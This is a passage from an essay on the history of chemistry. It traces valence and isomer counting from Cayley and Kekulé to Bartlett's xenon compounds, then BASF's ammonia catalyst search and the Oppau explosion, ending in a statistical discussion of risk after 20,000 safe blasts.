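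Valence is closer to a mechanistic theory than Mendeleev's table is. A chemist can derive a molecule's possible structures from its atoms and a rule about how they connect. Couper compared this to understanding words by studying their letters. But chemists learned the valences from observation. They could not explain why carbon has four bonds rather than five, or what holds two atoms together, so they could not predict where the rule would fail.

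### Counting the alkanes

The simplest cases are the alkanes, compounds of carbon and hydrogen with only single bonds and no rings. Four carbon atoms can form a chain of four, or a chain of three with the fourth attached to the middle one. Hydrogen atoms fill the remaining bonds, which gives two butanes, both C₄H₁₀. Compounds with the same molecular formula but different structures are called isomers.

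Five carbon atoms can form three pentanes: a chain of five, a chain of four with a branch on the second atom, and one atom bonded to the other four. There are five hexanes. One is a chain of six. Two have a chain of five with a branch on either the second or the third atom (a branch on the fourth is the same as one on the second, read from the other end). Two have a chain of four, with either two branches on one of the middle atoms or one branch on each. Chemists have found exactly these butanes, pentanes and hexanes.

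The same reasoning rules compounds out. Between them, *n* carbon atoms have room for 4*n* bonds. Joining them up without a ring takes *n* − 1 links, and each link uses one place on each of two atoms, so the number of places left for hydrogen is

$$4n - 2(n-1) = 2n + 2$$

Five carbon atoms can hold at most 12 hydrogen atoms, so C₅H₁₄ is impossible. Each ring or additional bond between carbon atoms uses up two of those 12 places, so the number of hydrogen atoms has to be even, and C₅H₁₁ is impossible too.

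The English mathematician Arthur Cayley treated molecules as branching diagrams. In *On the Mathematical Theory of Isomers*, Cayley (1874) counted the alcohols that result from replacing one hydrogen atom of an alkane with an OH group. There are three alkanes with five carbon atoms. The straight chain has three different places for the OH, and the chain with one branch has four. The third alkane has only one, since its outer carbon atoms are all equivalent and its central atom has no hydrogen to replace, so there are eight alcohols in total. For one to four carbon atoms the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 4. Chemists knew of exactly that many, but they knew of only two of the eight alcohols with five carbon atoms.

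Cayley didn't think this counted against the theory. He suggested that the missing alcohols might be undiscovered, or might exist only at temperatures nobody had reached. He also allowed that a diagram might have to meet some further condition to represent a real compound. Chemists eventually made all eight alcohols, but larger molecules do have to meet a further condition. For example, nobody has made the alkane C₁₇H₃₆ in which four bulky groups surround a single carbon atom, because there isn't enough room for them.

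In 1875 Cayley counted the alkanes with up to thirteen carbon atoms, but he miscalculated the totals for twelve and thirteen (the correct totals are 355 and 802). *On Cayley's Enumeration of Alkanes* (Rains and Sloane, 1999) corrects his lists.

The count is the maximum number of compounds the theory allows. A chemist who has found two of the eight predicted alcohols has learned little about whether the theory is true, but a ninth would show that it was wrong or incomplete. Mendeleev's table provided few tests of this kind, since it was mainly a guide to what chemists should look for. Chemists could also use the valence rule to work out what they should never find, and they could discover an exception without looking for one.

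### Benzene

Counting was most useful for benzene, C₆H₆, the parent compound of many dyes and drugs. Benzene has eight fewer hydrogen atoms than hexane, so its carbon atoms must form rings or multiple bonds. According to Rocke, more than 200 possible structures for it obey the valence rules. To choose among them, chemists had to count the compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms.

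In 1861 and 1862 chemists thought there were two benzenes, two toluenes and two or three benzoic acids. Rocke remarks that nobody would have proposed Kekulé's ring while these counts were accepted. By 1864 other experiments had shown that they were wrong. Replacing one hydrogen atom in benzene now seemed always to give a single product, and replacing two seemed to give three. Kekulé warned a friend that in his forthcoming paper "the good parts are not new, and the new parts not good." The paper, which proposed a ring of six carbon atoms, appeared two weeks later, in January 1865.

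We can see why a ring fits by numbering the corners of a hexagon from 1 to 6. The corners are all alike, so replacing a single hydrogen atom gives only one compound. If that replacement is at corner 1, a second can be next to it (2 or 6), two corners away (3 or 5), or opposite (4). These are the ortho, meta and para compounds.

In 1874 Wilhelm Körner, a former assistant of Kekulé's, showed how to tell the ortho, meta and para compounds apart, again by counting. In the para compound the four free corners of the ring are equivalent, so adding a third group can give only one product. The ortho compound can give two products and the meta compound three. Körner confirmed this pattern with the three dibromobenzenes and used it to work out the positions of the bromine atoms in each.

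But a different structure gives the same counts. In 1869 Albert Ladenburg proposed that benzene's carbon atoms are at the corners of a triangular prism, with a single bond along each edge and no double bonds. Two substituents can then be on the same triangle, at the two ends of an upright edge, or diagonally across a side face, which again makes three compounds. Körner's test cannot separate the prism from the hexagon either, because these compounds would give three, one and two products respectively. The counts match because joining each corner of a hexagon to its two meta corners and its para corner, instead of to its neighbours, produces two triangles with three links between them, which is a prism.

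Chemists therefore needed another kind of evidence. According to the Science Museum's *Model of space formulae for Benzene*, the prism was rejected because it could not explain the properties of some disubstituted compounds. In the prism, the diagonal compound would also have two mirror-image forms, which no one has found. Ladenburg's prism is nonetheless a possible molecule, as the valence rule implies. Chemists made it in 1973, and it is far less stable than benzene.

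Kekulé's hexagon implied one compound too many. To give each carbon atom four bonds, he alternated single and double bonds around the ring. Two neighbouring substituents could then have either a single or a double bond between them, so there should be two ortho compounds and four disubstituted products in all. Chemists found only three. In 1872 Kekulé suggested that the single and double bonds rapidly change places, which would make the two ortho compounds the same. This was accommodation, because he proposed it mainly to correct the count. It was also close to the truth, since in the quantum-mechanical account that came some sixty years later, the electrons spread evenly around the ring and all six bonds are alike.

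### Carbon in three dimensions

Chemists did find one more isomer of lactic acid than the valence rules allowed. The acid from sour milk and the acid from muscle have the same atoms with the same links between them, but only the muscle acid is optically active, meaning it rotates the plane of polarised light. Johannes Wislicenus concluded that the atoms in the two acids must be arranged differently in space.

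In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff in the Netherlands and Joseph Le Bel in France independently proposed how this could happen. Van 't Hoff pictured the carbon atom at the centre of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, with its four bonds pointing to the corners. Four different groups can occupy the corners in two ways, which Merz compares to a right-hand and a left-hand glove. The number of known forms of CH₂Cl₂ also supports the tetrahedron. If the bonds lay flat in a square, the compound would have two forms, with the chlorine atoms at adjacent or opposite corners. Chemists know of only one, which fits a tetrahedron because any two of its corners are adjacent.

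*Molecules and Croquet Balls* (2004) calls the idea of the molecule as a truly spatial arrangement one of the great revolutions in nineteenth-century chemistry. Like Ramsay's new column for argon, the idea was introduced to fix a problem in an existing scheme and later led to predictions that could have proved wrong.

A carbon atom bonded to four different groups is asymmetric and can be right-handed or left-handed, so a molecule with *n* such atoms has up to 2ⁿ forms. Tartaric acid has two, which gives four forms: right-right, left-left, right-left and left-right. But its two halves carry the same groups, so the right-left form turned end over end is the left-right form. That leaves three forms, and the right-left one should be optically inactive because the effects of its two halves on polarised light cancel out. Louis Pasteur had found all three by 1853, so this was again a known fact,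 but nobody had been able to derive it before.

The German chemist Emil Fischer tested the rule on a harder case, the aldohexoses, which are the family of sugars that includes glucose. They have four asymmetric carbon atoms in a chain whose ends differ, so there should be 2⁴ = 16 of them. When Fischer began work on sugars in 1884, chemists knew only glucose and galactose.

Fischer worked out which of the sixteen arrangements belonged to glucose largely from symmetry. Oxidising both ends of the chain makes the ends alike, and four of the sixteen sugars then become symmetrical and optically inactive. The product from glucose is active, so glucose is one of the other twelve. In 1891 Fischer made a new sugar, gulose, that gives the same product as glucose, so glucose must turn into a different sugar when the two ends of its chain change places. Mannose, which differs from glucose at only one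 carbon atom, stays the same. A few more steps left one arrangement and its mirror image. Fischer couldn't tell those two apart by counting, so he picked one, and in 1951 Johannes Bijvoet used X-rays to show that Fischer's guess was right.

Fischer and his students made many of the missing sugars, and other chemists made the last of the sixteen in the 1930s. The textbook *The Theory of Valency* (1909) omitted most of this branch of chemistry because whole books already covered it.

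The sixteen sugars are closely related, and most of the work was filling gaps in a known family. Van 't Hoff also predicted that some allenes with no asymmetric carbon atom would exist in two mirror-image forms, each of which would rotate polarised light. In an allene, one carbon atom has double bonds to both of its neighbours. Van 't Hoff treated a double bond as two tetrahedra sharing an edge, so the middle tetrahedron of an allene shares two opposite edges. Opposite edges of a tetrahedron are at right angles, so the two groups at one end of the molecule lie in a plane at right angles to the two groups at the other end. If the two groups at each end differ from each other, the molecule is different from its mirror image.

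It took sixty years to check van 't Hoff's prediction. In 1935 Peter Maitland and William Mills at Cambridge made an allene with a benzene ring and a naphthalene group at each end, and it was strongly optically active. Physicists had a theory of the chemical bond by then, but van 't Hoff had made his prediction without one, using only the tetrahedron and carbon's valence of four.

### Compounds that broke the rule

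Phosphorus forms both PCl₃ and PCl₅. Kekulé held that an element's valence never changes, so he regarded PCl₅ as a loose combination of PCl₃ and Cl₂ rather than a true molecule. He had some evidence, since PCl₅ splits into these two when heated. But in the 1870s Edward Thorpe made PF₅, a gas that does not decompose as easily. Most chemists came to accept that some elements have several valences, and Merz notes that valence lacks the "absolute fixity" of combining weights. However, each extra valence allows more compounds, which makes the rule harder to refute.

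Cobalt caused a different problem because CoCl₃ can take up six molecules of ammonia, even though chlorine already fills cobalt's valence of three and each nitrogen atom has already used its three bonds. The Danish chemist Sophus Jørgensen tried to keep to the valence rule by proposing that the ammonia molecules link in chains, as carbon atoms do. In 1893 Alfred Werner proposed that cobalt also has a second kind of valence, which holds six groups around it at the corners of an octahedron.

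Werner argued for an octahedral arrangement by counting isomers. With four ammonia molecules and two chlorine atoms around the cobalt, a flat hexagon or a prism would give three isomers, as with benzene, and an octahedron would give two. Chemists knew only a green one. Werner made a violet one in 1907, and nobody has found a third. The rule he proposed after the old one failed also limited the number of possible compounds, so it could have failed in the same way.

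Couper's prohibition lasted until 1900, when Moses Gomberg, at the University of Michigan, tried to join two carbon atoms that each carried three benzene rings. His product reacted quickly with oxygen and with iodine, and he concluded that it contained triphenylmethyl, a free group whose central carbon atom has only three bonds. The rings crowd the central atom, so two of these groups join only weakly and separate easily. Other chemists argued about his conclusion for a decade before most accepted it, and carbon's valence of four remained a rule with a known kind of exception.

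Chemists could not draw structures for the boron hydrides that obeyed the valence rules. Boron has a valence of three, so its simplest hydride should be BH₃, but the simplest that Alfred Stock could isolate, in work he began publishing in 1912, was B₂H₆. Two boron atoms have a total of six valences. Bonding the atoms to each other uses two, which leaves enough for only four of the six hydrogen atoms.

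### Electrons and the noble gases

In 1916 the American chemist Gilbert Lewis proposed that a bond is a pair of electrons shared between two atoms, and that atoms tend to share electrons until they have eight in their outer layer. Carbon has four outer electrons, so it forms four bonds to reach eight. Nitrogen has five and forms three bonds, which leaves it with an unshared pair. Chemists later realised that the nitrogen in ammonia bonds to cobalt through this pair. Triphenylmethyl has one unpaired electron.

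Lewis could not give a physical reason why electrons pair. Walter Heitler and Fritz London gave one in 1927 by applying quantum mechanics to two hydrogen atoms. If the electrons have opposite spins, both can concentrate between the two nuclei, which lowers the energy and holds the atoms together. Hydrogen has a valence of one because the resulting molecule has no unpaired electron left to bond with a third hydrogen atom, and so repels it.

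B₂H₆ still didn't fit, because it has too few electrons for a pair in every bond. In 1943 Christopher Longuet-Higgins, then an undergraduate at Oxford, argued that two of its hydrogen atoms form bridges between the boron atoms. In the modern account, a single pair of electrons holds together the three atoms in each bridge.

The theory of eight electrons also seemed to explain why the noble gases form no compounds, since all of them except helium have eight outer electrons, and helium's only layer is full with two. Previously, the only evidence had been failed experiments, such as Henri Moissan's attempt in 1895 to combine argon with fluorine. Linus Pauling predicted in 1933 that xenon would combine with fluorine, but two of his colleagues tried it without success. Most chemists still believed the noble gases were completely inert, a false belief that this partial theory of the mechanism had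 strengthened.

In 1962, Neil Bartlett, at the University of British Columbia, disproved the belief that xenon could not form compounds. He had found that platinum hexafluoride gas can take an electron from an oxygen molecule. He then noticed in a table of measured energies that removing an electron from a xenon atom takes almost the same energy, about 12.1 electronvolts. When he mixed xenon with platinum hexafluoride at room temperature, a yellow-orange solid formed immediately. Within months other chemists had made simple fluorides of xenon. Bartlett had predicted the reaction by comparing two measured numbers, without a new theory of bonding.

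## The search for an ammonia catalyst

The valence rules account for ammonia's formula, NH₃, but not for how to make it quickly. Nitrogen and hydrogen can stay mixed at room temperature for years without reacting. At the start of the twentieth century, farmers and explosives makers depended on nitrates from Chile, and chemists hoped to replace them with ammonia made from the nitrogen in air. They needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Chemists had known of such substances since the early nineteenth century, as Ertl (2007) recounts in *Reactions at Surfaces*. By 1908 they could calculate how much ammonia they could hope for at a given temperature and pressure, but not which solid would catalyze the reaction. The German chemical company BASF found one by testing thousands.

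### How much ammonia was possible

The reaction runs in both directions:

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

The amount of ammonia stops rising when ammonia breaks up as fast as it forms. A catalyst speeds up both directions equally, so it can't raise this limit, which chemists call the equilibrium. The forward reaction gives off heat, so there is more ammonia at equilibrium when the gas is cooler. It also turns four molecules into two, so high pressure helps. For a starting mixture of one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen, the share of ammonia *x* at a pressure of *P* atmospheres follows from

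$$\frac{x}{(1-x)^2} = 0.325\,K P$$

where *K* depends only on the temperature. Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol published these values in 1908, which Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, reproduces:

| Temperature | *K* | Ammonia at 30 atmospheres (measured) | Ammonia at 1 atmosphere (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 °C | 0.00068 | 0.65% | 0.022% |
| 801 °C | 0.00036 | 0.34% | 0.012% |
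| 901 °C | 0.00021 | 0.21% | 0.007% |

The same data implied about 8 per cent ammonia at 600 °C and 200 atmospheres. Haber was extrapolating in both temperature and pressure, but thermodynamics gave him the form of the curve, which made this much safer than extrapolating from two measurements alone.

Walther Nernst, a physical chemist in Berlin, had proposed a theorem in 1906 for calculating such equilibria from heat measurements alone. His results disagreed with Haber's first measurements, and the two men argued about the discrepancy at a meeting in Hamburg in 1907. Nernst reported 0.896 per cent ammonia at 685 °C and 50 atmospheres (Haber's later figures imply about 1.2 per cent). According to the Catalysis Society of Japan (2023), Nernst ended by regretting that his results ruled out industrial production.

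Haber had been just as pessimistic in 1905. He changed his mind when he realised that a plant could tolerate a low yield per pass if it removed the ammonia after each pass over the catalyst and sent the remaining gas round again. The plan still required very high pressure and a far more active catalyst than anyone had. By then Haber and Nernst were arguing over fractions of a per cent in the equilibrium yield, but they could not use thermodynamics to determine whether the catalyst that the process needed existed.

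### Haber's osmium

In March 1908 Haber signed a contract with BASF to develop the process. He and Le Rossignol tried iron, nickel, chromium, manganese, uranium and osmium, a rare metal that worked unexpectedly well. On 2 July 1909 three visitors from BASF came to see their apparatus demonstrated. A problem with a bolt delayed the demonstration so long that Carl Bosch, who later industrialized the process, left before it began. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw liquid ammonia drip from the machine, which ran for several hours at about 175 atmospheres. Haber and Le Rossignol patented the use of osmium at pressures above 100 atmospheres.

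Osmium was scarce. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) put the world's stock at a few kilograms, which BASF bought. Osmium in its active, finely divided form also turns into a volatile oxide on contact with air, so BASF would have gradually lost even that stock. Uranium was easier to buy, but traces of oxygen or water ruined it.

### Thousands of two-gram samples

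Mittasch ran the search for a replacement, and he first needed an easy way to test materials. According to the International Fertilizer Association (2023), the team built small high-pressure reactors, each with a removable cartridge that held about 2 grams of catalyst, and tried nearly every element in the periodic table. A chemist could swap the cartridge and start the next test. Bosch recalled that 24 of these reactors were in use day and night for years.

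The chemists then had to test every sample in the same way so that they could compare the results. They usually passed nitrogen and hydrogen over the sample at a set temperature, pressure and flow, and measured the ammonia in the gas that came out. In later work of this kind, *Aluminum Oxide Activation of Iron Catalysts for Synthesis of Ammonia* (Mittasch and Keunecke, 1932) reports between 8.5 and 11.6 per cent ammonia from iron catalysts at 500 °C and 200 atmospheres, depending on how the sample was prepared. Haber's formula gives a maximum of about 18 per cent under those conditions, so the chemists knew how much they could still improve the yield, but not how to do it. The BASF team also ran samples for long periods, because a catalyst that lost its activity after a week would be useless in a factory.

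Pure iron did badly in these tests, as it had for Haber. Late in 1909, the team tried iron made from magnetite, a natural iron oxide, from Gällivare in northern Sweden. It worked far better than the other iron samples. All the samples were mostly iron, so the improvement probably came from something else in the ore. To identify it, Mittasch's chemists added other substances to pure iron, first singly and then in combinations.

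By January 1910 Mittasch had a mixed catalyst that performed about as well as osmium. Haber wrote to BASF's board that he had tried iron hundreds of times in pure form, and that it "finally worked in an impure state."

The useful additions are called promoters, substances with little catalytic activity of their own that make a catalyst more active or longer lasting. BASF settled on iron with alumina (aluminium oxide) and potash (a potassium compound). The chemists also identified poisons, which disable a catalyst even in small amounts. Sulphur was one of the worst. The company made its hydrogen from coal, and the gas contained hydrogen sulphide, which the factory had to remove before the gas reached the iron.

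Most substances added to an iron catalyst don't promote it. Larson and Brooks (1926), in *Ammonia Catalysts*, added 16 oxides to iron one at a time, and only five helped, including those of aluminium, silicon and zirconium. When they mixed two chemically similar promoters, the pair did about as well as either alone. This began a classification, since a chemist with one good promoter could now guess that adding a chemically similar one would help little.

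### How many tests?

Published totals for the search range from 2,500 to 20,000, mainly because some writers count materials and others count tests. The International Fertilizer Association gives more than 2,500 formulas in 6,500 runs up to 1910, though other histories give these figures for about 1912. Bosch counted 20,000 "separate examinations" over the years, including work to improve the catalyst after its discovery. A German school reference, Lernhelfer's *Alwin Mittasch*, lists 20,000 tests on more than 3,000 catalysts.

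These figures are consistent. If the team made 6,500 runs between July 1909 and the end of 1910, it made about 83 a week, and at that rate 20,000 runs would have taken between four and five years. Johnson writes of 50 to 100 different materials a week and more than 20,000 materials in all, but he has probably confused materials with tests, since Bosch, who was in charge of the project, gives his number as a count of tests. The best estimate is therefore around 3,000 materials, each tested six or seven times on average.

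Mittasch found the successful type of catalyst, based on iron, about six months after Haber's demonstration. The team can hardly have run more than a few thousand tests by then, so most of the 20,000 came afterwards. Those later tests improved the recipe without replacing iron, which makes it unlikely that BASF missed a much better catalyst among the cheap mixtures it could think of.

### Guesses about mixtures

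Thirty metals can form 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible sets of three, even without varying the proportions. A few thousand materials cannot cover all these possibilities, so Mittasch must have had some way of choosing which to test.

Beer's biographical entry *Mittasch, Alwin* explains that Mittasch had spent several years at BASF trying to capture nitrogen in other compounds, including nitrides, which are compounds of nitrogen with a metal. He supposed that an ammonia catalyst briefly forms a nitride, and he remembered that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides, such as alumina. This hunch gave him a reason to test oxides as additives before he understood what they did.

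Bosch made a similar claim in his Nobel lecture. He said the team had formed a "broadly correct idea" of how the mixtures worked "at the very outset", and quoted a BASF patent of April 1910 as evidence. According to the patent, the added substances form a barely visible skeleton inside the metal that stops the metal's surface from deteriorating. But the patent came three months after Mittasch's successful result, so it can't show whether the chemists had the idea before they found the catalyst or afterwards, to explain it. Beer's account is better evidence that an idea guided the search, since the nitride work ended in 1909, before Mittasch's result.

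Other guesses were misleading. Haber and Mittasch had both insisted on pure materials in the laboratory, which is normally good practice but kept them from noticing what impurities could do. Johnson concludes that the only way to find a suitable catalyst was to make and test each one. That is a little too strong, given the hunch about oxides, but nobody at BASF could have predicted the yield of a particular mixture before measuring it.

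### Why the steel tubes burst

In 1910 Bosch built two larger steel tubes for production and, as a precaution, housed them in a reinforced concrete chamber. Both burst after 80 hours. Bosch remarked that if he had filled them with osmium, the world's supply would have disappeared. The chemists had tested the catalyst under factory conditions in small reactors, but air had kept the outer, pressure-bearing parts of those reactors cool. In the new tubes, the steel that held the pressure was also hot.

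Bosch first tried the method that had worked for the catalyst. His team tested every metal that might protect the steel, but hydrogen either destroyed the metal or passed straight through it. Bosch suspected that nitrogen was causing the damage, but chemical analysis found none in the steel. He had trained as a metallurgist, so he also examined the burst tubes under a microscope. The carbon-bearing crystals that give steel its strength had vanished from the inner wall. Hydrogen had entered the hot steel and removed the carbon.

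Bosch used separate parts of the converter wall to hold the pressure and to keep the gas in. A thin lining of soft steel, which has little carbon to lose, kept the gas in. Around it he put a strong steel jacket with small holes drilled through it, so that any hydrogen that seeped through the lining could escape before it did damage. The first converter of this kind dates from March 1911. Bosch believed that hydrogen formed a brittle compound with the iron. Later studies showed that the cracks came mainly from methane, which formed when hydrogen reacted with carbon in the steel and built up inside the metal under great pressure. Bosch was able to design the wall despite getting the chemistry partly wrong, because he knew where the hydrogen went.

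### A century of promoted iron

BASF's first ammonia factory began production in September 1913 at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen. BASF's *Science around us* (2013) describes one of its modern plants, which still passes the gas over a catalyst at more than 400 °C and 150 atmospheres. The company now makes the hydrogen from natural gas rather than coke, and modern alloys have replaced Bosch's lining.

The catalyst has changed less. In a review of the reaction, the Stanford chemist Boudart noted that BASF's original iron catalyst was still in use, with a few more promoters, and that recent advances had come mostly from engineering, despite extensive work on the mechanism. D'Alessandri, Filippi and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of the Ammonia Synthesis Catalyst 'AmoMax®-CASALE'*, likewise found only incremental improvement in over a hundred years until recently. They call a new catalyst a breakthrough,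 but they work for the two companies that sell it, so the claim deserves some caution. The new catalyst is also iron-based, made from wüstite, an oxide with less oxygen than magnetite.

The one commercial alternative to promoted iron is ruthenium on graphitised carbon, with two promoters. The oil company BP began developing it in the 1970s, and it became the first new type of ammonia catalyst to reach the market since BASF's. Ruthenium is a rare metal like osmium, which it resembles chemically.

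### How iron splits nitrogen

The triple bond between the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule is among the strongest chemical bonds, according to Physics Today's *Nobel chemistry prize honors career in surface science*. Chemists argued for decades about whether the molecule splits on the iron catalyst before it reacts with hydrogen or takes up hydrogen while still whole.

From the 1970s the German chemist Gerhard Ertl studied the question on single crystals of clean iron in a vacuum chamber, where he could measure which atoms were on the surface. He found separate nitrogen atoms there, and fewer of them when hydrogen was also present, because the hydrogen was using them up. The nitrogen molecule therefore splits first, and hydrogen atoms then join each nitrogen atom one at a time, making NH, NH₂ and finally NH₃, which leaves the surface. Splitting the nitrogen is the slowest step and normally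 limits the rate of the whole reaction. Ertl also found that potassium speeds up the splitting, which explained one of Mittasch's two promoters some seventy years after Mittasch had found it.

The other promoter took longer to understand in the real catalyst, which is a much messier material than a clean crystal. *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (Fritz Haber Institute, 2025) describes how researchers observed a commercial catalyst under working conditions with an electron microscope. The important stage is activation, when the starting oxide turns into a porous form of iron. Oxides of aluminium, silicon and calcium form a cement-like material that holds the pores open, while mobile potassium spreads over the iron and sets the rate. BASF's chemists had guessed well about the supporting structure in their 1910 patent, which described much the same one.

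None of this changed the standard recipe much. The institute describes the industrial process as largely unchanged for over a century, and presents its findings as an aid to designing the next generation of catalysts. Factories had used alumina and potash for decades before anyone could explain what they did. Knowing the mechanism was more useful for choosing new materials, because chemists then knew which property of a metal to compare.

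### Between molybdenum and cobalt

If splitting nitrogen is the slow step, a good catalyst has to bind nitrogen atoms firmly enough to pull the molecule apart. But if a metal binds them too firmly, they don't react with hydrogen and instead block the surface, so the best metal should bind nitrogen with intermediate strength.

Logadottir, Rod and colleagues, in *The Brønsted-Evans-Polanyi Relation and the Volcano Plot for Ammonia Synthesis*, made this quantitative in 2001. They used approximate quantum-mechanical calculations to find two energies for a range of metal surfaces. One was the energy barrier to splitting a nitrogen molecule, *E*ₐ, and the other was the binding energy of a single nitrogen atom, Δ*E*. The two lie close to a straight line:

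$$E_a = \alpha\,\Delta E + \beta$$

The constants α and β are nearly the same for all the metals studied, provided the atoms at the reacting site have the same arrangement. A chemist can therefore use Δ*E* alone to estimate how easily a metal splits nitrogen. Stronger binding makes Δ*E* more negative and so lowers the barrier. Plotting the expected speed of the reaction against Δ*E* gives a curve that rises to a peak and falls again, known as a volcano plot.

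The best pure metal catalysts for ammonia synthesis, iron, ruthenium and osmium, are all in the same column of the periodic table. Molybdenum, to the left of that column, binds nitrogen too strongly, and cobalt, to the right, binds it too weakly. In *Catalyst Design by Interpolation in the Periodic Table*, Jacobsen, Dahl and colleagues (2001) reasoned that a surface containing both molybdenum and cobalt should have an intermediate binding energy, close to the value at which catalytic activity peaks. The method resembles Mendeleev's averaging of an element's neighbours, but it orders metals by nitrogen binding energy instead of atomic weight, and a chemist can fill the gap between two metals by mixing them.

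Jacobsen (2000), in *Novel class of ammonia synthesis catalysts*, reported that Co₃Mo₃N, a compound of cobalt, molybdenum and nitrogen, was more active than the commercial iron catalyst when promoted with caesium. That result was published in May 2000, before the paper on interpolation, which came out in August 2001. Jacobsen worked on both and may have had the idea before he made the compound, but the publication dates don't establish this. The case is therefore weaker evidence of prediction than the discovery of gallium.

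A cleaner test came later, for the reverse reaction, which breaks down ammonia to release hydrogen. Chemists used nitrogen binding energies and the same kind of interpolation to choose iron–platinum and iron–palladium, then made them and found both more active than the separate metals. But Chemistry World's *Computational studies using quantum calculations could provide a framework* reports a warning from Dionisios Vlachos of the University of Delaware, whose group found a nickel–platinum catalyst for this reaction. He said most researchers had assumed that a mixed metal's properties lie between those of its component metals, but they need not. His group calculated the properties of the mixed surface directly instead of interpolating.

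### Predicting an untested material

Suppose a chemist in 1930 had all the records of the BASF search and Larson and Brooks's results, and a colleague asked him about an untested mixture. If it was iron with an amount of alumina between two amounts already tested, he could answer with some confidence. If it was iron with an unfamiliar oxide, he could say only that about one in three oxides had helped. For cobalt with molybdenum, the evidence conflicted. Larson and Brooks had found cobalt inactive and molybdenum good only at 550 °C, which suggested that cobalt would add nothing to the mixture. But Bosch's team had patented molybdenum catalysts in 1910 and thought them excellent, particularly in mixtures. The records contained no explanation of why a metal that is inactive alone should improve another.

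With the volcano plot, a chemist can make an estimate for that mixture before preparing any of it, and can rule out most of the 435 pairs. But the estimate covers only one property. It leaves out how long the material lasts, what it costs and how much sulphur it tolerates, all of which mattered at BASF. D'Alessandri and colleagues warn that even simple laboratory tests on powder are not enough to judge a new catalyst for industrial use. Their own catalyst is based on an iron catalyst that had already run in more than a hundred plants.

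Chemists now often use the two methods together. *The ammonia-synthesis catalyst of the next generation (2001)* describes ruthenium catalysts that came from a "knowledge-based approach using a parallel screening procedure". The researchers used what they knew to choose candidates, then tested many of them side by side, as Mittasch had.

Chemists could use nitrogen binding energies to predict how well a metal would catalyze ammonia synthesis, which they could not do from the BASF records. But they had no reason to rank metals by nitrogen binding until they believed that splitting nitrogen was the slow step. Mendeleev found a workable variable for ordering the elements without knowing why it worked, whereas the variable for catalysts came from research on the mechanism, some ninety years after Mittasch found his iron catalyst.

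## The Oppau explosion and the limits of repeated testing

BASF could tolerate thousands of failed catalyst samples, but an explosion at its Oppau works on 21 September 1921 killed more than 500 people. The works turned ammonia into fertiliser, which hardened in storage, and workers broke it up with small explosive charges. They had done this many thousands of times without an accident before part of the store detonated.

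### A new way of drying

BASF had reasons to think the blasting was safe. The fertiliser was a mixture of two salts, and the company's chemists knew that one of them could explode. In the winter of 1919–20 they tested small samples of different mixtures and found that enough of the other salt made the mixture almost inert. They chose a recipe with a safety margin, and the factory regularly analysed its output to check that it matched.

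The blasting then seemed to prove them right. BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion* reports more than 20,000 earlier blasts, all without problems. *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster* (Kristensen, 2016) reports that the factory's managers estimated 20,000 to 30,000.

In the winter of 1920–21 BASF kept the fertiliser's recipe the same but introduced a new drying process, which made it drier and easier for farmers to spread. From late April 1921 workers dried the fertiliser directly in the silo that later exploded, and at the end of May they changed the arrangement again. They fired 100 to 120 blasting shots in May and June to clear part of the silo, and about 13 more on 20 September in a heap that had built up over the summer. The first shot the next morning probably set off the explosion. Roughly a tenth of the 4,500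 tonnes in the silo detonated and left a crater 165 metres long.

The official death toll was 559. The historian Haller, in *Das Explosionsunglück in der BASF vom 21. September 1921*, breaks this down into 140 BASF employees, 298 people working there for other firms, 22 people outside the works, and 99 missing or unidentified people. A Bavarian relief report of 1925 gave 561, which may be the origin of the figures in the 560s that Kristensen could not trace. Hörcher (2016), in *Oppau 1921*, gives 507 and notes that sources differ. The main day shift was due to start half an hour later, so the toll could have been much higher.

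### What 20,000 clean blasts could show

Suppose every blast has the same chance *p* of detonating the store, regardless of how earlier blasts went. The chance that *n* blasts in a row are all safe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a long clean run very unlikely, and statisticians usually rule out any value that would give such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

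$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided *n* is above 30. For 20,000 clean blasts, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.015 per cent, or about 1 in 6,700, on the risk per blast, with 95 per cent confidence.

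That risk is small for one blast, but BASF would have gone on blasting for years. The table shows the chance of at least one explosion in a further series of blasts.

| Further blasts | If the risk is at the upper limit | By a milder estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 53% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 33% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 50% |

The last column gives a milder estimate because the upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. The milder estimate uses a method from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats all values of *p* as equally likely before the first blast. After *n* clean blasts, it gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* will be clean too. Even by this estimate, another 20,000 blasts had a 50% chance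 of causing an explosion.

If each accidental explosion killed 559 people, the upper limit of 0.015 per cent risk per blast would mean an average of one death for every twelve blasts. To be equally confident that another 20,000 blasts carried a total risk below 1 per cent, BASF would have needed about 6 million blasts without an accident, 300 times as many as it had.

BASF's chemists no doubt thought the risk was far smaller, and for the old product they may have been right. Their confidence came from laboratory tests, in which they had in effect classified mixtures as explosive or inert by composition. They could not have got it from counting blasts, and the long record of safe blasting added less support than it seemed to.

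### Which blasts count

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent trials and a constant probability. Shots in one heap are not independent, because if the heap cannot explode, all of them will be safe. Thirteen shots in one heap may therefore provide little more evidence than a single test. The probability stays constant only while the fertiliser stays the same in every respect that affects whether it explodes.

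How much evidence BASF had on the morning of 21 September therefore depends on which earlier shots count as the same trial:

| Shots counted as the same trial | Number, all clean | Upper limit on the risk per shot |
|---|---|---|
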